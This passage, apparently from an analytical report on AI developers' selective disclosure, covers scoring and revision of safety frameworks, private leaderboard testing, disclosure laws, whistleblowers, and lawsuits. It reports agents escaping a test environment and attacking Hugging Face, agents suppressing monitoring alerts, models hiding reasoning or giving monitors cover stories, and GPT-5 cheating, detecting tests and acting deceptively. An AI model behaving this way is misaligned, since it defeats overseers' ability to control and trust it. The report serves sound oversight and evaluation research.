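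The exact scores depend on the scorers' judgement. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20. Another assessment, AI Lab Watch, also counted evidence from outside the frameworks, and gave Meta 5 per cent and DeepMind 20. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, which came third in their assessment.

Stelling and colleagues accept that they scored promises, so a careless company with a long policy may score higher than a careful one with a brief policy. They note that xAI had promised in its draft framework to share evaluation results, but released its model Grok 4 without a model card, a short document describing a model and its tests. A company could also earn points for promising an outside audit and then hire a weak auditor.

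### Promises that change

Developers also revise their frameworks, so a score can go out of date. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions to see whether a reader of the developer's announcement or list of changes would learn what had changed. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, threshold, or how firmly it bound the company.

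Developers published some account of eight of the revisions, which contained 392 material changes. For 64 per cent of these changes, the developer didn't say both that the particular commitment had changed and in which direction. That figure includes vague accounts, such as a statement that some group of commitments had changed. For 30 per cent of the changes, the developer gave no hint at all. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them.

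Developers were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. Excluding newly added commitments, three quarters of the changes weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Of the weakenings that came with an account, 70 per cent were not clearly announced, compared with 52 per cent of the strengthenings. For example, Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI "substantially accelerating" research compared with 2020–2024, and gave a doubling as an example. It replaced this with acceleration "from historical rates" and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

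Zhu doesn't infer an intention to deceive, since the people who write the announcements may be more enthusiastic about what they have added. Anyone with both versions can also compare them. Language models did much of the coding, and nobody except Zhu coded the changes independently. On a sample of the changes, two other models classified 52 and 55 per cent as not clearly announced, against Zhu's 58. The line between a clear announcement and a vague one is therefore uncertain, but the tendency to announce improvements more clearly held in seven of the eight revisions.

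### System cards and test results

Brundage and colleagues found that system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms and give little detail about their methods. A scorer who checks only whether a card mentions outside testing will therefore give too much credit.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, sets more useful criteria. To meet one of its minimum requirements, a developer must state whether a test could provide strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous capability. For full credit, the developer must also say which scores would point each way, justify them, and state whether it chose them before or after running the test. The timing matters because a developer that chooses the passing score afterwards can always report a pass. Developers can meet these requirements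 without publishing dangerous test questions.

The largest recent audit, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), combined about 102,000 published test results of every kind for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. It grouped the results by model, benchmark and scoring method, and 96.5 per cent of these groups lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. The missing details were often the maximum answer length or the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary.

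In 180 cases, both the developer and an outsider had reported results for the same model on the same benchmark. The outsiders supplied 17 per cent of the basic details on average, and the developers supplied none. This suggests that outsiders document their tests somewhat better, though neither group did it well. Some details may be missing because nobody copied them from a longer report into the databases that Reuel and colleagues used.

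Ninety-eight per cent of the pairs of models and benchmarks had results from only one party, so readers usually had no other score to compare. In 181 cases, several organisations had reported the same measurement, and in about half of these their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5 per cent threshold. Undocumented differences in settings could cause such disagreements even if no one had chosen a flattering number.

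### The private entries on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called Arena, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and picks the better one. The organisers turn these votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, in which each AI model *i* has a strength *β*ᵢ and beats model *j* with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*β*ⱼ − *β*ᵢ)). On the usual scale for such ratings, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64 per cent of the time.

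Companies could also enter unreleased models under code names, see their scores in private, and withdraw the models. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tried to count these entries in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Between January and March 2025, they used a script to collect 5,864 contests in which they asked the models who they were. Models with names such as "goose" and "kronus" replied that Meta had trained them.

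*The Leaderboard Illusion* identified 27 private Meta models on the main leaderboard shortly before the company released Llama 4, along with ten from Google and seven from Amazon. Another 16 Meta models were on a separate image leaderboard. According to the paper's conference abstract, one provider tested 27 models and made only one public, which entered in second place. The count relies on models identifying themselves correctly, but the leaderboard's operators did not dispute it in their reply to the paper.

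Publishing the best of several scores exaggerates a model's quality even if every vote is honest. Each score contains random error, so the highest probably belongs to a model that was lucky. The expected value of the highest score, max(*β̂*₁, …, *β̂*ₙ), is greater than the expected value of any single score *β̂*ₖ, as long as the scores vary.

The size of the effect is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of models with an average score of 1200. They report in their summary that picking the best of 10 raised the expected score by about 100 points, but in their main text they give a gain of about 50 points for the best of 20. LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these figures depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the models varied. Its own simulation, starting from real Arena data, gave a gain of about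 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

Differences in how widely the models' scores vary explain most of this gap. If scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, the best of 10 models is on average 1.54*s* above the mean, the best of 20 is 1.87*s* above it, and the best of 50 is 2.25*s* above it. A gain of 100 points from 10 models therefore implies an *s* of about 65, a gain of 50 points from 20 models implies about 27, and the operators' figure of 11 points from 50 models implies about 5.

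The two sides were also measuring different things. The operators object in *Feedback on Figure 7* that the simulation mixed random error with real differences between the models. If a company tests 20 different models and releases the best one, part of the gain is real, and the operators see nothing wrong with a leaderboard helping a company find its best model. Only the part due to luck is a bias, and it shrinks as votes accumulate.

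Singh and colleagues also ran a test on the real leaderboard. They entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. The operators replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that can publish the higher score benefits from this noise. The margins were roughly 20 points either way, a standard deviation of about 10, so the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high.

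The operators' better defence is that people keep voting on a model after its release, so its lucky start matters less over time. But a company can announce its rank on launch day, when the bias is greatest. At the time of the dispute, a new model's score could include votes from before its release. The operators promised that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, they would mark such a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

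Singh and colleagues called private testing an undisclosed policy that favoured a few companies. The operators said they had published their rules in March 2024 and that any company could enter as many models as capacity allowed. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They say Cohere entered private models only to run these experiments, while the operators say it has entered nine since January 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues found no private entries from academic laboratories, although the rules may have been formally open to everyone.

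By April 2026 the rules still let companies test several private versions and gave the results only to the company, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). Scores that included votes from before a release were labeled "preliminary" until enough new votes arrived. This addresses scores inflated by early luck, but readers still don't learn how many versions a company tested. The researchers had wanted Arena to limit private entries and permanently publish every score.

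This is unusually direct evidence of selective disclosure, because outsiders could count tests whose results were never published. But Singh and colleagues never saw the scores that Meta kept private, so they can't say how much better the published model looked than the rest. Turner's group, by contrast, could read the unpublished antidepressant trials in the regulator's files.

### What the law makes developers disclose

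California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of rules for AI, reproduces the legislature's finding that some developers' voluntary reports were not "consistent and sufficient". Large developers must now publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only in-house. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk.

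Developers give other information only to the state. They send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and report serious safety incidents to it, normally within 15 days. The state's public records law doesn't cover these reports. Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could later check the justifications against the full text, which readers of the public version can't see.

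New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, largely follows California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Its requirements are due to take effect in January 2027, so developers have not yet filed anything under it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) also lists a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026.

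In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Signatories must review their safety framework at least once a year and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, explaining how and why the framework changed. They must also send the office a detailed safety report on each model. The public is entitled to summaries at most, and only where publication would help assess or reduce the risks. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could enforce these duties from August 2026.

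One early filing shows both the benefits and limits of compulsory disclosure. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its existing voluntary policy, and promised to list changes to the framework as well as justify them, which is more than California requires. By July 2026 the list covered four versions. But according to Zhu, Anthropic had removed the three earlier texts from the site that hosted them, so readers couldn't check the list against them.

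The laws have not yet made revisions noticeably clearer. Zhu found that developers did not clearly announce 60 per cent of material changes in three revisions from before SB 53 took effect, and 67 per cent in five from afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made no difference. The law requires developers to justify a change to their framework, but not to list every commitment they altered. Zhu proposes requiring such a list, with the direction of each change. A marked-up copy would also work, and Anthropic already publishes one for most revisions of its voluntary policy, though not for the largest.

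Penalties may be too weak to change much. California can fine developers up to $1 million for breaking their own frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what would count as a violation. Vague promises are harder to break, so the fine could encourage developers to make their frameworks vaguer. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes a similar problem with laws on training data, where a developer may rationally prefer the penalty for disclosing nothing to the copyright or privacy lawsuits that honest disclosure could bring.

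Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that new laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favour disclosure "behind closed doors". This is still a large improvement for officials at the AI Office, because confidential reports can include details that would be dangerous to publish, but it does little for researchers or members of parliament who can't read them. Unless AI regulators publish what they safely can, including how many tests each developer ran, outsiders will be in the same position as the doctors who never saw the failed antidepressant trials.

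## Insiders, leaks and lawsuits

An audit can show that a developer left something out of its public documents, but usually only people inside the company know why. Outsiders learn the reasons from employees who quit, employees who talk to reporters anonymously, and government lawyers who can demand records. Some of these people have grievances and others have a case to win, so the companies' answers matter as much as the accusations.

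### Findings that hurt the business

OpenAI employs economists to study how AI affects jobs and the wider economy. In 2025 WIRED reported that the company had grown reluctant to publish their work when it showed AI doing economic harm. Four unnamed people told WIRED that at least two members of the team had left partly for this reason, Landymore writes for the website Futurism. One was Tom Cunningham, who left in September and now works at METR, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*.

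Cunningham explained his departure in a parting message to colleagues. Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, a summary of the WIRED report, says he complained of a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and serving as the company's de facto advocacy arm. OpenAI answered that it had hired a chief economist and widened the team's work to cover AI's uses, benefits and effects on society. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had urged the company to act as a responsible leader and "take agency for outcomes". He could have meant that OpenAI should help solve the problems its economists find, or that it should be more cautious about publicising them.

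Cunningham's message is better evidence than an anonymous remark, because he put his name to it and sent it to people who could have contradicted him, but it is still one person's reading of events. Proving suppression would require a finished study with unwelcome results and a record of who stopped it and why. OpenAI's answer doesn't settle the matter either, since a team can study more subjects and still publish less bad news.

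Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, had an earlier dispute of this kind with OpenAI. He ran its AGI Readiness team until he left in October 2024, when the company disbanded the team. Fortune (2024) reported that he was not the first person there to have trouble over research they wanted to publish. His experience makes him a well-informed but not neutral advocate of outside audits.

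At Google DeepMind, the reported motive is mostly competition. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had made it harder to publish research, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists. Researchers now needed several approvals, and some papers had to wait six months. The blogger Berkowitz, who also summarises the report, says the delay could apply to "strategic" papers on generative AI. DeepMind replied that the process saved researchers wasted effort by telling them early on what they could publish, and that it still published hundreds of papers a year.

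A six-month delay to protect a commercial lead is ordinary trade secrecy, and the public eventually gets the paper. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports a more serious claim by the scientists, that DeepMind held back work in which Google's own models performed poorly and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Withholding the first kind would be clear selective disclosure. The second kind would have embarrassed a rival, so Google's wish to look good can't explain withholding it, though fear of retaliation might. If the scientists are right, people who read only the published papers would think too well of both companies' models. DeepMind does publish hundreds of papers, but that doesn't rebut a claim about the work it left unpublished.

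### Questions that nobody was supposed to ask

The OpenAI and DeepMind accounts are about withheld evidence. Accounts of strategic ignorance are rarer. The most detailed recent one comes from Meta and is about virtual-reality headsets.

In September 2025 two former Meta researchers testified before a US Senate subcommittee. Jason Sattizahn accused the company of manipulating research "to cover up dangers" across its products (*Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, 2025). Cayce Savage said she had led research on young people's safety in virtual reality and concluded that Meta was not interested in it (*Statement of Cayce Savage*, 2025). Four other current or former employees supported them anonymously. The six alleged that Meta had lawyers screen, edit and sometimes veto sensitive safety research after Congress began asking questions in 2021, according to AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify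 company buried child safety studies* (2025). They said the lawyers aimed to "establish plausible deniability".

Two of the allegations show the difference between not knowing and hiding what one knows. WCPO's *Whistleblowers say Meta hid harms to children on its virtual reality platforms* reports that Savage's superiors explicitly told her not to study what kinds of harm children were experiencing, which would mean Meta never found out. Sattizahn described an order to erase evidence Meta already had that people had solicited children in Germany.

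Congress had become interested in 2021 because another employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal research on how Instagram affected teenagers. Sattizahn and Savage said that Meta responded by learning not to create such documents, according to techyes' *Meta whistleblowers hearing virtual reality*. Proctor noticed a similar reaction among companies after the tobacco papers came out. A leak can therefore inform the public but leave fewer documents to find later.

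Meta rejected the allegations as a few examples stitched together into a false narrative. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022. The reply at the hearing was that this figure was a "lie by avoidance", because the complaint was about what lawyers did to the studies. The drafts with the lawyers' edits could settle which questions the studies left out, which the number of approved studies can't.

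This evidence shows how a company could steer research on its AI models or chatbots without falsifying anything, though it does not show that Meta did so. AI developers have a similar legal motive. By November 2026, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm its chatbot had allegedly done to children and adults, and an internal study of such harm could be used as evidence in court.

AI developers have also openly chosen not to look for certain risks. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its safety framework required it to track, and said it would deal with the problem through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. Usage rules don't measure how persuasive a new model is, though they may well be a sensible way to limit political manipulation.

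Other choices became public after accidents. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the test. Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies during the company's own tests, and Anthropic said those models had been running without the safety monitoring it uses on public versions.

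Testers who want to know the most a model can do have a good reason to switch off the safeguards that make it refuse, because otherwise the test will measure its refusals. Monitoring is different because it usually doesn't change a model's score, and without it staff may miss what the model does. OpenAI had some monitoring, but it failed to flag what the agents were doing. Neither company's admission suggests that anyone wanted to remain ignorant. Haste, cost or misplaced trust in the test environment would explain the same decisions.

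Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that published safety tests may not have represented how developers used their models. He inferred this from the incidents and did not identify a test that a developer had misreported.

METR has said that disclosure duties may discourage developers from looking for problems. Economic models of testing predict this when a law requires developers to publish whatever they find but not to run particular tests. The closest real example here is Meta's alleged reaction to the Haugen leak, though that was not a response to a disclosure duty and concerned social media rather than AI. An AI developer's record of cancelling a test because of a reporting duty would be much stronger evidence.

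### Fears about models that outsiders can't test

On 24 November 2026 Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources. It reported that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models. The sources said that these models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning altogether while others gave their monitors a deceptive cover story. Employees feared that executives would put profit before safety, and some wanted the companies to stop training new models.

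An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that Anthropic might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

Outsiders can't check the employees' claims about particular models, but some of their broader worries already appear in OpenAI's own publications. In October, the company reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. On these points, the employees disagreed with their managers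 about what to do, and their complaint doesn't depend on a hidden finding.

We also can't tell from the story how common these fears are. Two dozen people are a small part of two large workforces, and worried employees have more reason than contented ones to call a reporter. An anonymous survey of all technical staff, run by someone outside the companies, would give a better idea. The survey would become more useful if the companies kept their best models for internal use, an option their employees were debating, because outside evaluators would then lose even the black-box access that customers have.

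### What silences insiders and what protects them

Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a *non-disparagement agreement*, a promise never to criticise the company. People who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which for some made up most of their wealth. After the news site Vox revealed the terms, OpenAI apologised, dropped the clause and released most former employees from it. While the agreements were in force, outsiders could learn little from how few former employees complained.

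Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Meta, published a memoir critical of the company in 2025. Meta persuaded an arbitrator to stop her promoting it because she had signed such a clause, and she sued the company in June 2026. The following month, Senator Chuck Grassley cited her lawsuit in a letter to Meta about alleged retaliation against two of the six researchers behind the virtual-reality disclosures. Grassley (2026) called those disclosures to Congress lawful. The alleged retaliation remains unproven, but the allegation alone could deter other researchers from coming forward.

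Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct. In a 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, current and former AI company employees pointed out that this leaves a large gap, because many of the risks that concerned them involved no illegal conduct. California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. Since January 2026, the developers it covers may not punish certain employees for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or about a violation of the act. Contracts can't take this right away. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

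The protection is narrow. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents, and the act defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. It does not protect an economist who thinks the company is suppressing a study of job losses, or any employee who goes to the press, as the sources for the Axios story did. Under the AI Act's timetable, the European Union's general whistleblower directive extends to breaches of that Act from August 2026, but it too requires a breach.

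There are good reasons for some of these limits. An employee with access to a model's weights or to instructions for making a weapon could do enormous harm by publishing them, and a company can't let each employee decide alone what is safe to release. A confidential report to an official avoids that danger, but the public may never hear about the problem unless the official acts.

### California's case against OpenAI

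On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and of knowingly testing dangerous models without enough oversight. The complaint says OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state says OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

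If the figures are right, the public knew of about a third of the incidents, and it learned of the larger number only because investigators had the power to ask. The figures don't show how serious the other incidents were. Some may have been trivial, and OpenAI may have found others only recently while going back through old records. A list of when each incident happened, when OpenAI discovered it and what the agents did would resolve most of this uncertainty.

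The state says it has asked for such details and not received them. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. According to the complaint, the company has so far provided public information, "self-serving blog posts", redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and only general descriptions of selected incidents. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singled the company out for a problem that every major AI developer had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack and would keep working constructively with the attorney general.

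The state makes these allegations "on information and belief", meaning that it believes them but doesn't claim to know them first-hand. It alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. This wording leaves open whether someone saw the signs and chose not to follow them up, which would make the company's ignorance strategic, or whether nobody saw them, which would be a failure of monitoring. OpenAI says it realised it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

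A court could help answer this question through *discovery*, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand the other's records and question its witnesses under oath. The state could ask for the monitoring system's alerts, messages about whether to investigate them, and the names of those who approved the test. It could also compare internal incident reports with drafts of the public ones. Records like these would be the closest AI equivalent to the memos that exposed the tobacco companies' intentions.

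As of early December the lawsuit had produced no such evidence, and it may never do so. The parties could settle first. OpenAI could argue that its lawyers' advice is privileged, and a judge could reasonably order both sides to keep technical records secret because they explain how to break into computers. California might also win without establishing a motive, because its unfair competition law doesn't generally require proof of intent. If the parties settle, public access to the evidence will depend on whether the terms include publishing the records, as they did in the 1998 tobacco settlement.

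Florida's attorney general has also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* alleges that the company suppressed internal safety warnings about ChatGPT. If the case reaches discovery, it could reveal what the warnings said and who received them.

### The encryption flaws

In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI withheld a discovery and gave their reasons in a joint statement (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026). They said their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

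Anthropic and OpenAI did not name the encryption algorithms in which their models found flaws, and they will not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). The companies urged everyone to move faster to a set of newer federal standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. These standards rely on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. The companies said they would finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned.

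The case for secrecy is strong. A published method could let criminals read private messages or forge digital signatures before anyone had time to replace the vulnerable systems. Even from the name of an algorithm, attackers would learn where to look. The companies also disclosed the most useful fact for defenders, that the replacement works.

Still, because of the secrecy, a hospital that can't replace all its systems at once doesn't know which to replace first. Official warnings added to the confusion. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said in a joint statement that there was no immediate and widespread threat, but a separate NSA notice that day warned of "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets.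 The Rupture Brief notes that the companies did not say whether the flaws affect the type of mathematics that secures bitcoin.

The reason for keeping the dates secret is less clear. They might reveal something useful to a foreign intelligence service about how fast the models work, but an outsider would need them to check that the companies reported the weaknesses "promptly". An independent cryptographer with the right clearance could examine the dates and the findings, then publish a short opinion on whether the companies had withheld more than they needed to. The NSA has seen at least some of the evidence, but it is an awkward choice for that role because it breaks codes as well as defending them.

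The NSA may also have wanted less research. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), The New York Times reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In their statement, the companies did not announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

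When a company finds a weakness but withholds the result, somebody still knows about it and can warn others. But if the research stops, undiscovered weaknesses stay in use, and an attacker may find one first. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser made a similar argument in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), an essay the companies cite. She favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

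The companies' own account supports her. Two rivals found flaws separately within months of each other, so a third developer could plausibly do the same. A pause by both American companies would slow only the people who had reported the flaws they found. If the NSA did ask for a pause, it may have reasons it can't make public, such as evidence that spies were close to stealing the findings, but tighter security would address that danger more directly.

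The argument for secrecy will also weaken with time. Once banks, governments and websites have adopted the new standards, a description of the old flaws will be much less useful to attackers. It could still help spies decode encrypted messages they recorded before the change. Even so, the companies could commit to a date for an independent review of what they can safely publish, and release the dates of their discoveries before then.

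## Tests made with more and with less access

Outside evaluators can test a model themselves rather than rely on insiders' accounts of it, but the developer usually chooses which version they test, how long they have it, and what they learn about its training. Few published tests allow a direct comparison of results with more and less access. Those that do suggest that evaluators with less access would sometimes have drawn the wrong conclusion.

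### Levels of access and the mistakes they prevent

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for external tests of whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Each level combines access to the model, information about it, and time.

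| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, including the model's reasoning and a version without refusal training | Topics in the training data, safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning and the probabilities behind each output | Adds the methods of internal tests and the settings used in the product | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
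| AL3 | Adds white-box access | Adds a breakdown of the training data and full reports of internal tests | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, where the release depends on the result |

Even AL1 gives much more access than a customer gets, but some evaluators get less than AL1. Charnock and colleagues report that in 2025 outside evaluators had access to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 for a week or less.

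In a week, an evaluator can run ready-made tests and find obvious problems, but has little time to design new tests or repair broken ones. They may conclude that the model can't do a task when the test software was at fault. Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of 500, an evaluator who manages 200 runs has a 67 per cent chance of missing it (0.998²⁰⁰). Cutting that chance to 5 per cent would take about 1,500 runs.

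An evaluator who tests only the finished model may mistake a refusal for inability. Testing a *helpful-only* version, which has no refusal training, gives a better idea of what the model could do if its safeguards failed.

A model that doesn't refuse may still do badly because the evaluator's prompts failed to bring out its ability. A little *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a chosen set of examples, can bring it out. Without fine-tuning, an evaluator may wrongly conclude that the model lacks the ability. This mistake matters most when customers can fine-tune the model.

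AL2 also lets evaluators see how likely the model was to produce each piece of text. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a particular one-word answer, an evaluator who can only collect answers needs about 30,000 of them for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, and might stop after 1,000 and conclude that the model never gives it. An evaluator who can see the probabilities needs to ask the question only once. The probabilities are less useful for long answers, because a model can word the same dangerous advice in many different ways.

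*Reasoning traces* are the steps that many models write out before they answer. An evaluator who can't read them may assume that a model's good behavior is typical, when the model had noticed that it was being tested. The traces can also reveal cheating or *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

White-box access helps evaluators find behaviour that almost never appears. A model may have a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. An evaluator who doesn't know the trigger could send a million ordinary inputs and wrongly conclude there is no backdoor. Charnock and colleagues think such flaws would remain very hard to find with black-box access even if the evaluator had the entire training dataset, so information about a model can't fully replace access to its internals.

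An evaluator who doesn't know how a developer trained its model can misjudge it in either direction. If the training data contained the test questions, the evaluator may mistake memory for skill and overrate the model. If the developer penalised suspicious reasoning during training, the model may have learned to leave such reasoning out of its traces, and the evaluator will then be too reassured by them.

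### The argument of 2024 and the evidence since

The general case for deeper access predates these levels. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that evaluators can't cover the vast range of possible inputs by sampling outputs, and that white-box access gives them many more methods. Casper also worked on the 2026 access levels, so the two papers aren't independent.

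Experiments on open models, whose weights anyone can download, have since supported the argument. Charnock and colleagues cite studies in which white-box methods uncovered dangerous capabilities or misbehaviour that testers had entirely missed when they looked only at inputs and outputs. But they knew of no outside evaluator who had tested a closed model with full white-box access. The benefit for most frontier AI systems is therefore still extrapolated from open models, and researchers can't check it without the access they are asking for.

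There is more direct evidence about helpful-only models and reasoning traces, because developers have begun to share both. Much of it comes from evaluations of OpenAI's models.

### What METR learned from GPT-5's reasoning

METR spent three weeks evaluating the reasoning version of GPT-5 before OpenAI released it in August 2025. According to OpenAI's system card for the model, METR thought GPT-5 was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times faster, seriously mislead them about its abilities or sabotage their work, or copy itself and survive outside human control. METR also thought these conclusions would probably hold for somewhat more capable successors.

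METR mainly measured the model's *time horizon*, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate for GPT-5 was 2 hours 15 minutes (95 per cent confidence interval 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes), compared with 1 hour 30 minutes for OpenAI's earlier model o3. These figures were far too low to suggest any of the dangers METR was considering, unless GPT-5 was sandbagging.

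The reasoning traces helped METR judge whether GPT-5 was sandbagging. Another AI model reviewed the traces from 789 runs for METR and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. It did find many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). People who read some of the traces found that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned that it was in a test and changed its approach to suit the kind of test. It correctly identified METR's exact test environment in one run but guessed wrong in others. An evaluator who saw only the answers could have missed all this.

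If the runs were independent and the reviewing model never missed a case, finding no sandbagging in 789 runs would make it unlikely that GPT-5 sandbagged in more than about 0.4 per cent of such runs. If the reviewing model caught only half of the cases, the limit would be about 0.8 per cent. Reading more traces wouldn't help if GPT-5 had learned to leave signs of sandbagging out of them, so METR asked OpenAI about this.

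OpenAI's answers covered three assumptions behind METR's conclusions:

- **Training had not made the results misleading.** OpenAI said it hadn't artificially suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning.
- **The model was not an unexpected leap.** OpenAI said that its abilities fitted the trend in training compute, and that it had no particular reason to think the traces were harder to monitor than METR would assume.
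- **OpenAI had no contrary evidence.** It said it knew of nothing that directly contradicted METR's main results, and of no technique or internal tool that drastically improved the model's performance.

All of METR's conclusions rested partly on these assurances. Its conclusion about deception probably depended on them most, because a false answer about training would have undermined the evidence from the traces. METR said the background information made it much more confident than it had been in earlier pre-release evaluations.

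To check the assurances, METR would have needed something like OpenAI's training records, or interviews with the staff who trained the model. Written answers are useful even when unchecked, because a company that would prefer to keep quiet about a problem must either admit it or lie, and a later leak or lawsuit could expose the lie. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. They think the top two levels aren't yet feasible, so evaluators will have to take some things on trust for a while.

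The public has to take a little more on trust than METR did. Lucas Sato of METR wrote on LessWrong that the published report left out some longer extracts from the traces and the exact wording of parts of the checklist. He said the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone.

### The same model with and without refusal training

Apollo Research ran 26 tests of deceptive behaviour on GPT-5, with more than 4,600 samples. OpenAI reports that the release version acted deceptively in about 4 per cent of runs, compared with 8 per cent for o3. The helpful-only version did so in 28 per cent.

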